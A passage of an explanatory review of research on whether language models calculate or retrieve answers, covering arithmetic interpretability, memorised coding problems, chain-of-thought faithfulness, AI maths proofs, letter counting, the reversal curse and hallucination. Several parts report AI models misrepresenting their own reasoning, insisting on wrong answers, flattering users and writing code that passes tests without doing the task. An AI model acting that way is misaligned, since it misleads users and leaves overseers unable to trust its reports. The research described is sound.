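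Models may also have seen the original competition problems in training, as with the school problems in GSM8K. Using new problems for both versions would separate the effect of having seen a problem from the difficulty of interpreting a story.

Cao and colleagues found that training models on problems told as stories reduced the gap, but a sizeable part remained. Training a separate model solely to turn stories into mathematical problems did not help.

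## Do models work answers out or retrieve them?

A model can reach a right answer by calculating it or by recalling it, and it's often impossible to tell which from a test score. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for the steps that lead to an answer, mostly in fairly small models and simple tasks such as addition. Questions that nobody had answered before also provide evidence, because no training text could have contained the answers.

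### Adding without carrying

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B, solve problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out intermediate steps. About 200 neurons (roughly 1.5 percent) in each layer of the network's second half were enough to produce the right answers.

Most of these neurons responded to one simple property of the problem. One neuron responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even. No single neuron could pick out 158, but many of them raised its score slightly, and it ended up with the highest score.

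The researchers matched 91 percent of the important neurons to a recognisable rule of this kind. When they switched off the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models used neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

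Missing rules did not explain Llama3-8B's mistakes. The problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clearer division of labour in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons. They then checked what they found by changing the activity of the original model. It adds 36 and 59 roughly as follows:

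1. One group of features estimates the size of the answer. It responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60, and supports answers near 92.
2. At the same time, another group works out the last digit. It responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and supports answers ending in 5.
3. Later features combine the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

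A child would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The features the researchers found include no separate step for carrying. Instead, the estimate determines the tens digit, and it only needs to be within five of the true sum.

The model seems to have memorised that 6 plus 9 ends in 5, as most people have. But it uses this fact as part of a method that can add many pairs of numbers, so the answer comes from both memory and calculation.

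When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the 1. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add in a different way.

The features for 6 plus 9 also help with tasks that don't look like sums. In one example, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. It predicted 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with those for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If the model were only recalling the citation, that wouldn't explain why it made that particular mistake.

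### Clocks, months and long sums

Later work suggests that the neurons for addition are more organised than the word "bag" implies. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

To confirm this, the researchers copied internal activity from the problem "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model answered "February". In over 60 percent of cases, copying activity from a question about months into an addition problem made the model output either the expected sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100.

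In one layer, 28 neurons did most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent. Each group of these neurons tracks the remainder when the sum is divided by a particular number T, which is 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each group is like a clock with T hours, on which a number n sits at the angle 2πn/T.

For "four hours after 18:00", four of the groups work out the following remainders:

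| Divisor | Remainder of 18 | Remainder of 4 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 2 |

These remainders fit 2, 22, 42, 62 and 82, and the larger divisors can narrow the answer to 22. The smaller divisors help separate neighbouring numbers. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that distinguish odd from even sums, the model gave more probability to numbers next to the correct answer.

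Some of the separate heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues saw, such as a response to even numbers, may be parts of a system like this one. When the model gave the wrong month, it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. Copying its internal activity from these cases into an addition problem still produced the right sum 63 percent of the time.

Carrying is harder in longer sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers. There are nearly 10³⁰ such problems, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Because it writes each answer from left to right, it has to allow for carries from columns it hasn't reached yet.

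Wen and colleagues found that the model's internal activity follows a continuous quantity that they call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, for example, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds column is therefore:

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the model's estimate were 1.4 or 1.6, the carry would still be 1. But if the true value were 1.02 and the estimate 0.98, the carry would be 0 and the model would write a digit that was too small by one. Its errors were concentrated near these whole-number thresholds, and it usually added the digits within each column correctly.

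Errors caused by retrieval should depend on how familiar a problem or answer is, as GPT-4's errors did when it decoded ciphers. The addition errors instead depended on how close a sum was to a carry, which suggests calculation with limited precision.

This imprecision may come from training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained on multiplication in a suitable format developed an explicit representation of the carry. The paper suggests that large models use heuristics because their training data never required them to carry systematically. The way numbers are split into tokens also matters, since in *Convergent Evolution* (2026) it determined whether models trained from scratch on addition developed clock-like representations.

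### Intermediate steps and planned words

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed these features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead. The answer therefore depended on an intermediate step that the model didn't write down, and not only on a memorised link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

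The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both a two-step method and a shortcut to reach the same answer. Facts about Texas appear in many kinds of text, so the model's success also fits the finding that small networks combine facts more reliably after seeing them in varied combinations.

The model can also apply the same operation in different languages. When it gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features were active. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found using an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages.

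Another experiment suggested that a model can plan a rhyme before starting a line of verse, even though it predicts one token at a time. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed earlier words in the second line as well as the last one. The researchers also inserted a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with it 70 percent of the time.

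These examples show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases.

### Recognising a question from fragments

Some answers come largely from memory. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (2025), Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues at the University of Cambridge tested five models on 20 old programming problems from the website LeetCode and 20 that it published in March 2025, after all five models had been released. They first damaged the text of the problems by adding typos, deleting words or cutting off the end.

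At a damage level of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by 5 percent on the old problems and 49 percent on the new ones. Above 0.7, the models solved 122 of 900 old cases and none of the 900 new ones. Four researchers with strong coding and maths skills had judged all the coding problems damaged beyond 0.5 impossible to understand.

All five models solved a problem from only the fragment "Given a signed 32-bit integ". The full problem asks for a program that reverses the digits of an integer, which nobody could deduce from those words. Sendyka and colleagues call this eager pattern matching.

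The new problems were also harder for the models when the text was undamaged, which may explain part of the gap. Some of the damaged questions were easier to guess than the researchers suggest. One maths question broke off after "Is f(x) = 3^(x²−3)". A mathematician could guess that the question was whether the function is even or odd, and work out that it is even.

The researchers then wrote a problem that resembled a famous one. The original asks for the single median (middle value) of two sorted lists combined. The new version asked for the median of each list and did not mention sorting. All five models responded to the new version with a program for the original. But the new prompt contained the unfinished sentence "The overall run time complexity should be", so it looked like a damaged copy of the famous problem. The models may have been trying to repair it, as they had successfully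 done with other damaged text.

These models came out between July 2024 and February 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake. But they show that retrieval can look like problem solving when a test uses old questions.

Shortcuts can have the same effect even when the questions are new. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. As with the pictures of stars and moons, a right answer doesn't show that a model has found the intended rule, so a test also has to check which rule the model used.

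A model can also take a method from its training data without taking the answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated which training documents most influenced the answers of two models. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and differed from question to question. For maths questions, they usually didn't contain the answer but often demonstrated a method using formulas or code, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type.

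### Do the written steps matter?

Several experiments described by Quanta Magazine cast doubt on whether a reasoning model's chain of thought shows how it reached its answer. In 2025 Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct chains of thought with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Even after training only on correct chains, a model sometimes wrote an invalid chain followed by the right solution. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that rows of dots could work in place of readable steps.

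Another team, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, measured how much individual steps affected open reasoning models' answers to maths questions. Between 30 and 60 percent of the steps had very little effect, and removing half of them barely lowered performance.

These results make it risky to read a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer, but they are weaker evidence that the model retrieved it. Dots contain nothing that could cue a memorized solution, so they may help by giving the network more tokens to calculate with. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was also wrong, but it did calculate the sum.

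A reasoning step can have little effect on the answer and still be meaningful. Rodionov and colleagues found that much of a model's reasoning rechecks an answer it has already reached. A person who checks a sum twice could often skip the second check and still be right. In other tasks, the content of the steps clearly matters. Chang and colleagues' networks needed far less training data once they learned to write down the correct intermediate value.

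Kambhampati regards the chain of thought as a kind of memory aid. He argues that, because of the way language models are trained, describing their reasoning accurately would be harder for them than guessing the solution. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would". He said that anyone could check this in the chain of thought that OpenAI released with a geometry proof.

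OpenAI released a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought, so outside researchers can't remove or replace steps in the strongest models' chains to see whether the answers change. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models much incentive to describe their reasoning faithfully.

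### Proving what nobody had proved

Mathematics is a harder test of the claim that models retrieve their answers. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released an internal Claude model's solution to the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades.

The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. For example, when a globe spins, the line through its poles stays in place. Hilbert spaces extend the lengths and angles of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

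Claude proved that some operators have no nontrivial invariant subspaces by constructing such an operator. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) describes how the construction joins larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces. It uses nilpotent operators, which turn every vector into zero when applied enough times, and small perturbations to produce an operator on an infinite-dimensional space. Nilpotent operators are standard tools and usually have many nontrivial invariant subspaces, so the difficulty is joining the pieces in a way that leaves none.

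*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that a computer-checkable version of the proof passed three separate proof checkers, and confirms that the proof concerns Hilbert spaces. Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples on Banach spaces, a broader class, in the 1980s. In 2023, two preprints, one by Enflo, claimed that no counterexample exists on a Hilbert space. A model that repeated the latest published answers would therefore have been wrong.

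OpenAI had released a much larger set of results on 6 October. The 722 manuscripts reported solutions to, or progress on, 372 of about 4,000 problems the company had given to an unreleased model. They included a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation. Another result lowered the exponent for multiplying large matrices from about 2.37 to 2.25, so the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^2.25.

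*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model most of the problems in a single prompt, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that 127 of the solved problems came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only ten problems.

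### Search, borrowing and new ideas

Some of these results could come from searching through many possibilities. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain polynomial functions can be reversed. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, mathematician Andrew Blumberg said this was exactly what he would expect AI to be able to do. There are many polynomials to check, which is hard for people but not for machines.

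Blumberg's explanation fits the Jacobian result better than the invariant subspace result. A computer can check a candidate formula for the Jacobian problem directly. But showing that an operator on an infinite-dimensional space has no invariant subspace requires a proof, because there are infinitely many subspaces to rule out.

Counterexamples are also a minority of AI's results on open math problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count that djbinder published on LessWrong in December 2026, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

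A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't show where the ideas came from. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI researchers announced mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5 in October 2025 and faced a backlash because the model had found the solutions in existing papers. After OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, an academic suggested that its model may have drawn on his unpublished work. The company denies this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

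Other results clearly build on earlier work. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a result about the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of the zeros. Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent by combining two recent lines of research with a paper from 2000. A proof of the full hypothesis superseded this result in November, but the sources of the August result are unusually clear.

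Anthropic also identified a step that was Claude's own, which was to consider two parts of a mathematical space together, one for zeros on the line and one for zeros off it. The known results were enough for the proof only once someone saw how to use them this way.

OpenAI's result on the soficity problem, a question about infinite groups, also relied on recent papers by other mathematicians. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote one of those papers, called the solution "creative and at the same time elementary", Scientific American reported.

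Human mathematicians have in turn borrowed from AI. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the proof's main technique a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

### What the new proofs rule out

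Language models have written proofs that no one had written before, so they can't always be retrieving stored answers. Shortcuts are also a poor explanation for these proofs, because a familiar cue might suggest whether a conjecture is true but can't by itself supply a long argument in which each step has to follow from earlier ones.

Models could still be recombining familiar steps. A proof can be new even if each step resembles something in the training data, and Nadgir and colleagues showed this kind of recombination in networks on much simpler tasks. A model that writes a long chain of thought only has to be able to produce each step, even if it has never seen a similar proof as a whole.

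It can also make many attempts if it has a way to recognise a good one. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 3,000 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A model that usually guesses wrong could therefore solve the problem if something reliably rejects the bad attempts. Kambhampati and Mitchell both say that ordinary software around a model often does this. Bubeck says the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without a proof checker. According to thezvi, the model spent much of its effort on verification in the October results.

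If the model checks the proofs itself, that weakens the claim that it only matches patterns. A checker that accepted any step that looked familiar would also accept many false proofs. To reject those, the model has to apply logical rules to arguments it hasn't seen before, which is close to what people mean by a general procedure. It could still come up with ideas by recombination.

The evidence also doesn't rule out approximate retrieval, but mainly because the idea is loose enough to include even a proof that contradicts the most recent papers on its subject.

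The problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve could help test these accounts. If the model mostly recombines existing work, it should succeed more often on problems with many closely related papers than on others that experts consider equally difficult. OpenAI has not said which of the roughly 3,600 remaining problems its model tried and failed to solve, so nobody outside the company can make this comparison.

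## Which failures come from how models read, store and combine information?

In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could finally count the r's in "strawberry". Users soon found that it miscounted those in "cranberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 counted two r's instead of three. A month later, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.

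A system that reasons well can still fail if it can't read the letters of a word, retrieve a fact it has stored, or finish the necessary steps before it has to answer. In these cases, similarity to training examples is at most part of the cause.

### Counting letters

Before a model receives any text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens and replaces each one with a number. The number for a token such as "berry" doesn't show that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn spellings from patterns in its training text.

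Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models about the letters in strings of 4 to 10 characters and told them to reply only with a number. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Question | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a letter appear? | 89 | 77 |
| How many different letters are there? | 66 | 48 |
| Where does a letter first appear? | 65 | 44 |
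| Where does a letter last appear? | 63 | 32 |

The famous "strawberry" question is therefore of the easiest type. The number of tokens in a word had almost no relation to whether GPT-4o counted a letter correctly. The number of times the letter appeared mattered more. But GPT-4o's accuracy at finding a letter's position fell as the token containing that letter got longer, which suggests that tokenization obscures a letter's position more than its presence.

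In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on similar tasks, including giving the length of a word. With reasoning switched off, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7 percent for one-token words to 46.2 percent for words of six or more tokens. Words with more tokens usually have more letters, so length probably explains some of this drop.

Their comparison with random strings is more useful, because on most tasks the strings had the same lengths as the English words. The random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a statistically reliable difference, which is the opposite of what a preference for familiar text would produce. The other 172 comparisons showed no reliable difference. Larni and colleagues attribute the random strings' advantage mainly to tokenisation, since a token covered an average of 1.9 characters in random strings and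 3.2 in English words.

A model may also fail to use information it has about letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small open models how many times a letter appeared in a word, where the answer was one, two or three. The models had to answer immediately and scored close to 33 percent, which is chance. A simple classifier could read the count from their early and middle layers, but parts of the last layers lowered the right answer's score. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to most questions. This could be a shortcut, because a letter that appears in an ordinary word usually appears only once.

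Reasoning models can get round the problem by spelling words out, which puts each letter in a separate token. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked models to rebuild a text from a record of keystrokes.

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 never succeeded, while GPT-5 always did and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 94 percent. GPT-5 used far more tokens on such tasks, about 1,000 compared with about 20 for GPT-4. Spelling out also becomes impractical for long texts. When Larni and colleagues asked for the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, the best model was right 6.75 percent of the time.

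Products that answer quickly still made these mistakes in 2026. PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* describes how, in May, Google's AI Overview counted two p's in "Google". It also counted one r in "enigmatic" and spelled the word correctly only afterwards, so the spelling could not affect the count. In September, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounted the e's in a word and insisted that it was right.

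Pattern matching may explain which words a model gets right. Models succeed on "strawberry" and fail on "cranberry", as one would expect if they had stored an answer for the first word, and TechRadar suggests that the fix may have covered only specific cases. But a model needs a stored answer only because the letters in a word are hard for it to read.

### Long multiplication

Multiplying two four-digit numbers is hardest in the middle of the answer. Take 4,812 × 7,356 = 35,397,072. The last digit needs only one product, 2 × 6 = 12, which ends in 2. A rough estimate, 4,800 × 7,400 ≈ 35.5 million, is enough for the first digit. The thousands digit needs four products and a carry of 6 from the columns to its right:

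(2 × 7) + (1 × 3) + (8 × 5) + (4 × 6) + 6 = 87

The digit is therefore 7, with 8 to carry. A model that answers without writing anything down must do all of this internally for each middle digit.

*Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (2024) reports that small networks were less accurate on answer digits where more partial products overlapped. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) followed a network as it was trained to produce eight-digit answers. The network first learned two digits at one end and one at the other, then one more, but never learned the four in the middle. It learned them when given an additional training signal, so it was capable of the calculation even though ordinary training had not produced it.

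One paper attributes models' multiplication errors to the need to combine digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes them to the way models lay out the computation, since each step of school multiplication uses only two digits and a carry. The two explanations are partly compatible, because distant digits matter most when a model has to answer without written working, which breaks the task into short steps.

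Some recent models can do arithmetic without writing out the steps. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, report that GPT-5.5 got 98.5 percent of four-digit multiplications right this way, compared with 65.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33.2 percent for GPT-5.2. They caution that these figures are not a ranking. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

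*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of earlier research, attributes multiplication errors to superficial pattern matching. Models' trouble with middle digits is weak evidence for this, since most people would also get those digits wrong if they had to answer at once. The survey also reports that models could often give the first digit of a product but not the last. This is better evidence, because the last digit needs only one small multiplication. A model that estimates the size of the answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku partly does when it adds, would make this kind of mistake.

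### The reversal curse

If a model's training data contain the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model may learn to give the title from the name, but not the name from the title. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure of models trained on "A is B" to answer from B to A.

Barrington is a fictional person from a test by Berglund and colleagues. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that they had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions, then paired them at random so that no model could have seen the facts before. Some facts appeared in training only with the name first, and others only with the description first. This makes the test a good one, because a model can't answer correctly in the order left out of training by repeating a sentence it saw elsewhere.

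The main cause seems to be the direction of training. Because a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, the sentence about Barrington raises

P(title | name)

but gives the model no practice at

P(name | title).

In principle, a system could check every name it knows for the one that leads to the title. A model that answers immediately doesn't do this search.

BERT, an older type of language model, learns by filling in hidden words using the words on both sides. Its training can hide the name and show the title, or the other way round, so it is trained on the fact in both directions. Song and colleagues report that BERT avoids the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines a newer kind of model that also learns by filling in hidden tokens and is less prone to the problem. The paper also warns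 that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid question, because "Ann is a nurse" does not imply that any given nurse is Ann.

An ordinary language model can usually reverse a fact if the sentence stating it is in the prompt, since the model then doesn't have to retrieve the fact from what it learned in training. Attention heads can find the title in the prompt and copy the nearby name to the position where the model writes its answer, so the order of the title and name matters much less.

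More training data doesn't easily solve the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common word appears about 1/n as often as the most common one. If facts follow a similar pattern, most of them are rare, and many will appear in only one direction even in trillions of tokens. They also trained models on reversed text, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computing.

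As of 2026, most chatbots still learn from left to right, so the cause remains. A reasoning model may be able to work around the failure by recalling likely directors and checking each one's films.

Recombination, in Chang and colleagues' sense, would also predict that models fail to reverse facts, because swapping familiar fragments doesn't reverse a fact unless the model has learned in training that the reversed form behaves the same way. But BERT also learns from patterns in text, and it doesn't have this problem. The direction of training is therefore a more specific explanation than pattern matching. Similarly, people who know every line of a song may struggle to say which line comes before a given one.

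### Combining two facts

An example of a two-hop question is "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model may have learned both facts and still give the wrong answer if it has to reply immediately.

An ordinary transformer runs each token through its layers only once, so it has to recall the number 86 early enough for later layers to look up the element. Zhang and colleagues note that in earlier studies, models often retrieved the intermediate item correctly but did not use it in later layers.

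A model can answer a multi-step question correctly without combining the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because her name often appears near it. They therefore left out questions whose first and last items (here, Johansson and the United States) might have appeared together in the training data.

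*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) prevented models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, from relying on memorized answers by teaching them invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the step between them, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Memory of the complete answer can't explain those successes, so models can sometimes do both steps internally.

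Newer models do so more often. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published results on questions about real facts, including the one about Tesla. Without a chain of thought, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop questions, while Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31 percent and 7 percent.

The problem also occurs when every fact is in the prompt, so storage can't be the only cause. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with a prompt that gives three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks when one of those other three was born. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of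 their advantage over guessing.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* that larger models also tended to guess when the prompt contained distracting premises. When they trained a three-layer network on such questions, it guessed for a long time and then suddenly reached 100 percent accuracy. As with multiplication, the network could do the task but was slow to learn it.

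A chain of thought prevents many of these failures. Once a model has written "Tesla died at 86", only one step remains. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another. The model's accuracy quickly fell to chance without reasoning, but was nearly perfect at every level of reasoning effort. The number of tokens it needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Writing out steps doesn't supply a missing fact, though, and a mistake in the first step will usually make the second wrong.

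Karmim and colleagues found, using invented biographies, that training examples affect which facts a model can combine. But a model that answers correctly when it can write down the intermediate step must have both facts and some ability to combine them. If it fails when it has to answer immediately, the failure is better explained by a limit on how much it can compute before the first word than by how closely the question resembles its training data.

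### Old and new facts in long prompts

In 2023, researchers found that models used a fact in a long prompt most reliably when it was near the beginning or the end, and often missed it in the middle. Song and colleagues attribute some effects of the order of information in a prompt to the design of transformers. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the first tokens can influence everything that follows.

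Models can also fail when a prompt contains several versions of the same fact. If a hospital log records a patient's blood pressure 40 times and a model has to give the latest reading, it may give an earlier one. The latest reading is nearest the question, so a weakness in the middle of the prompt can't explain the error. Psychologists call this kind of error proactive interference, and people experience it when they type an old password by mistake. Wang and Sun (2025) studied it in language models in *Unable to Forget*, and Song and colleagues report that it affects models much more than people.

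A simplified calculation shows how old values could interfere. An attention head gives each earlier token a score and divides its attention in proportion to e^(score). If the current reading scores 3 points higher than each of n old readings, its share of the attention is:

e³ ÷ (e³ + n)

With one old reading, the current reading gets 95 percent of the attention. With 20 old readings it gets 50 percent, and with 200 it gets 9 percent. A real model has many heads and can learn to separate the scores more sharply, so this is only a rough illustration of the difficulty.

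Results for current models depend heavily on what fills the prompt. Long passages of Shakespeare barely affected Gemini 3 Flash, but nothing in the plays looked like a competing answer. A high average score can also hide a model's failure to tell old values from new ones. For example, OpenAI cites an index for GPT-5.5 that combines ten tests, only one of them designed for long documents.

A model can mistake an old blood pressure reading for the current one because the two are similar. Both readings are in the prompt, whereas pattern matching usually refers to similarity between the prompt and training examples. A test with invented names and random numbers could separate these two kinds of similarity. If models still gave outdated values, familiarity with the training data would be a poor explanation.

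## Which failures come from what training rewards?

A model may understand a question and still answer badly because training rewarded that kind of answer. It may invent a date instead of saying that it doesn't know, agree with a user who is wrong, or write a program that passes the tests but doesn't do what it's supposed to do.

Training can also teach a model to rely on a misleading cue, and this kind of shortcut is easy to confuse with a learned incentive. Researchers can test for the incentive by changing what earns a reward while keeping the question the same. If the behaviour changes too, the incentive matters. If the behaviour changes when only the wording does, the model is probably relying on a cue.

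### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it from many examples. But nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, and nobody could have worked out the missing entries in Chang and colleagues' random tables from the other entries.

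Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will face this problem from the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, an idea that comes from Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds a birdwatcher sees are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training data give a birthday that appears only once, about 20 percent of further statements would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the data. A model that imitates the data closely will write such statements about as often, and nearly all the dates in them will be wrong.

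For birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each, the paper proves that with at least 99 percent probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of one-offs and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. With s = 0.2 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9, so the lower bound is negative and doesn't rule out any error rate.

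The result applies to models after pretraining, when δ should be small. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because its output would no longer resemble the training text. Later training can therefore reduce hallucinations by teaching a model to decline to answer.

Facts that appear only once in the training data don't account for every invented fact. Models have often made up references to books and articles, although publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may simply store titles less reliably than a database does.

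*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory had no standard of truth apart from the source of the training text. If that source was Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counted as a hallucination, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, so this objection applies less to it.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 20 percent chance of being right, it scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could still score "I don't know" lower than an answer containing false statements.

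They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. If the model is right with probability p, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. "I don't know" always scores 0.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score when 20% sure | Average score when 80% sure |
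|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

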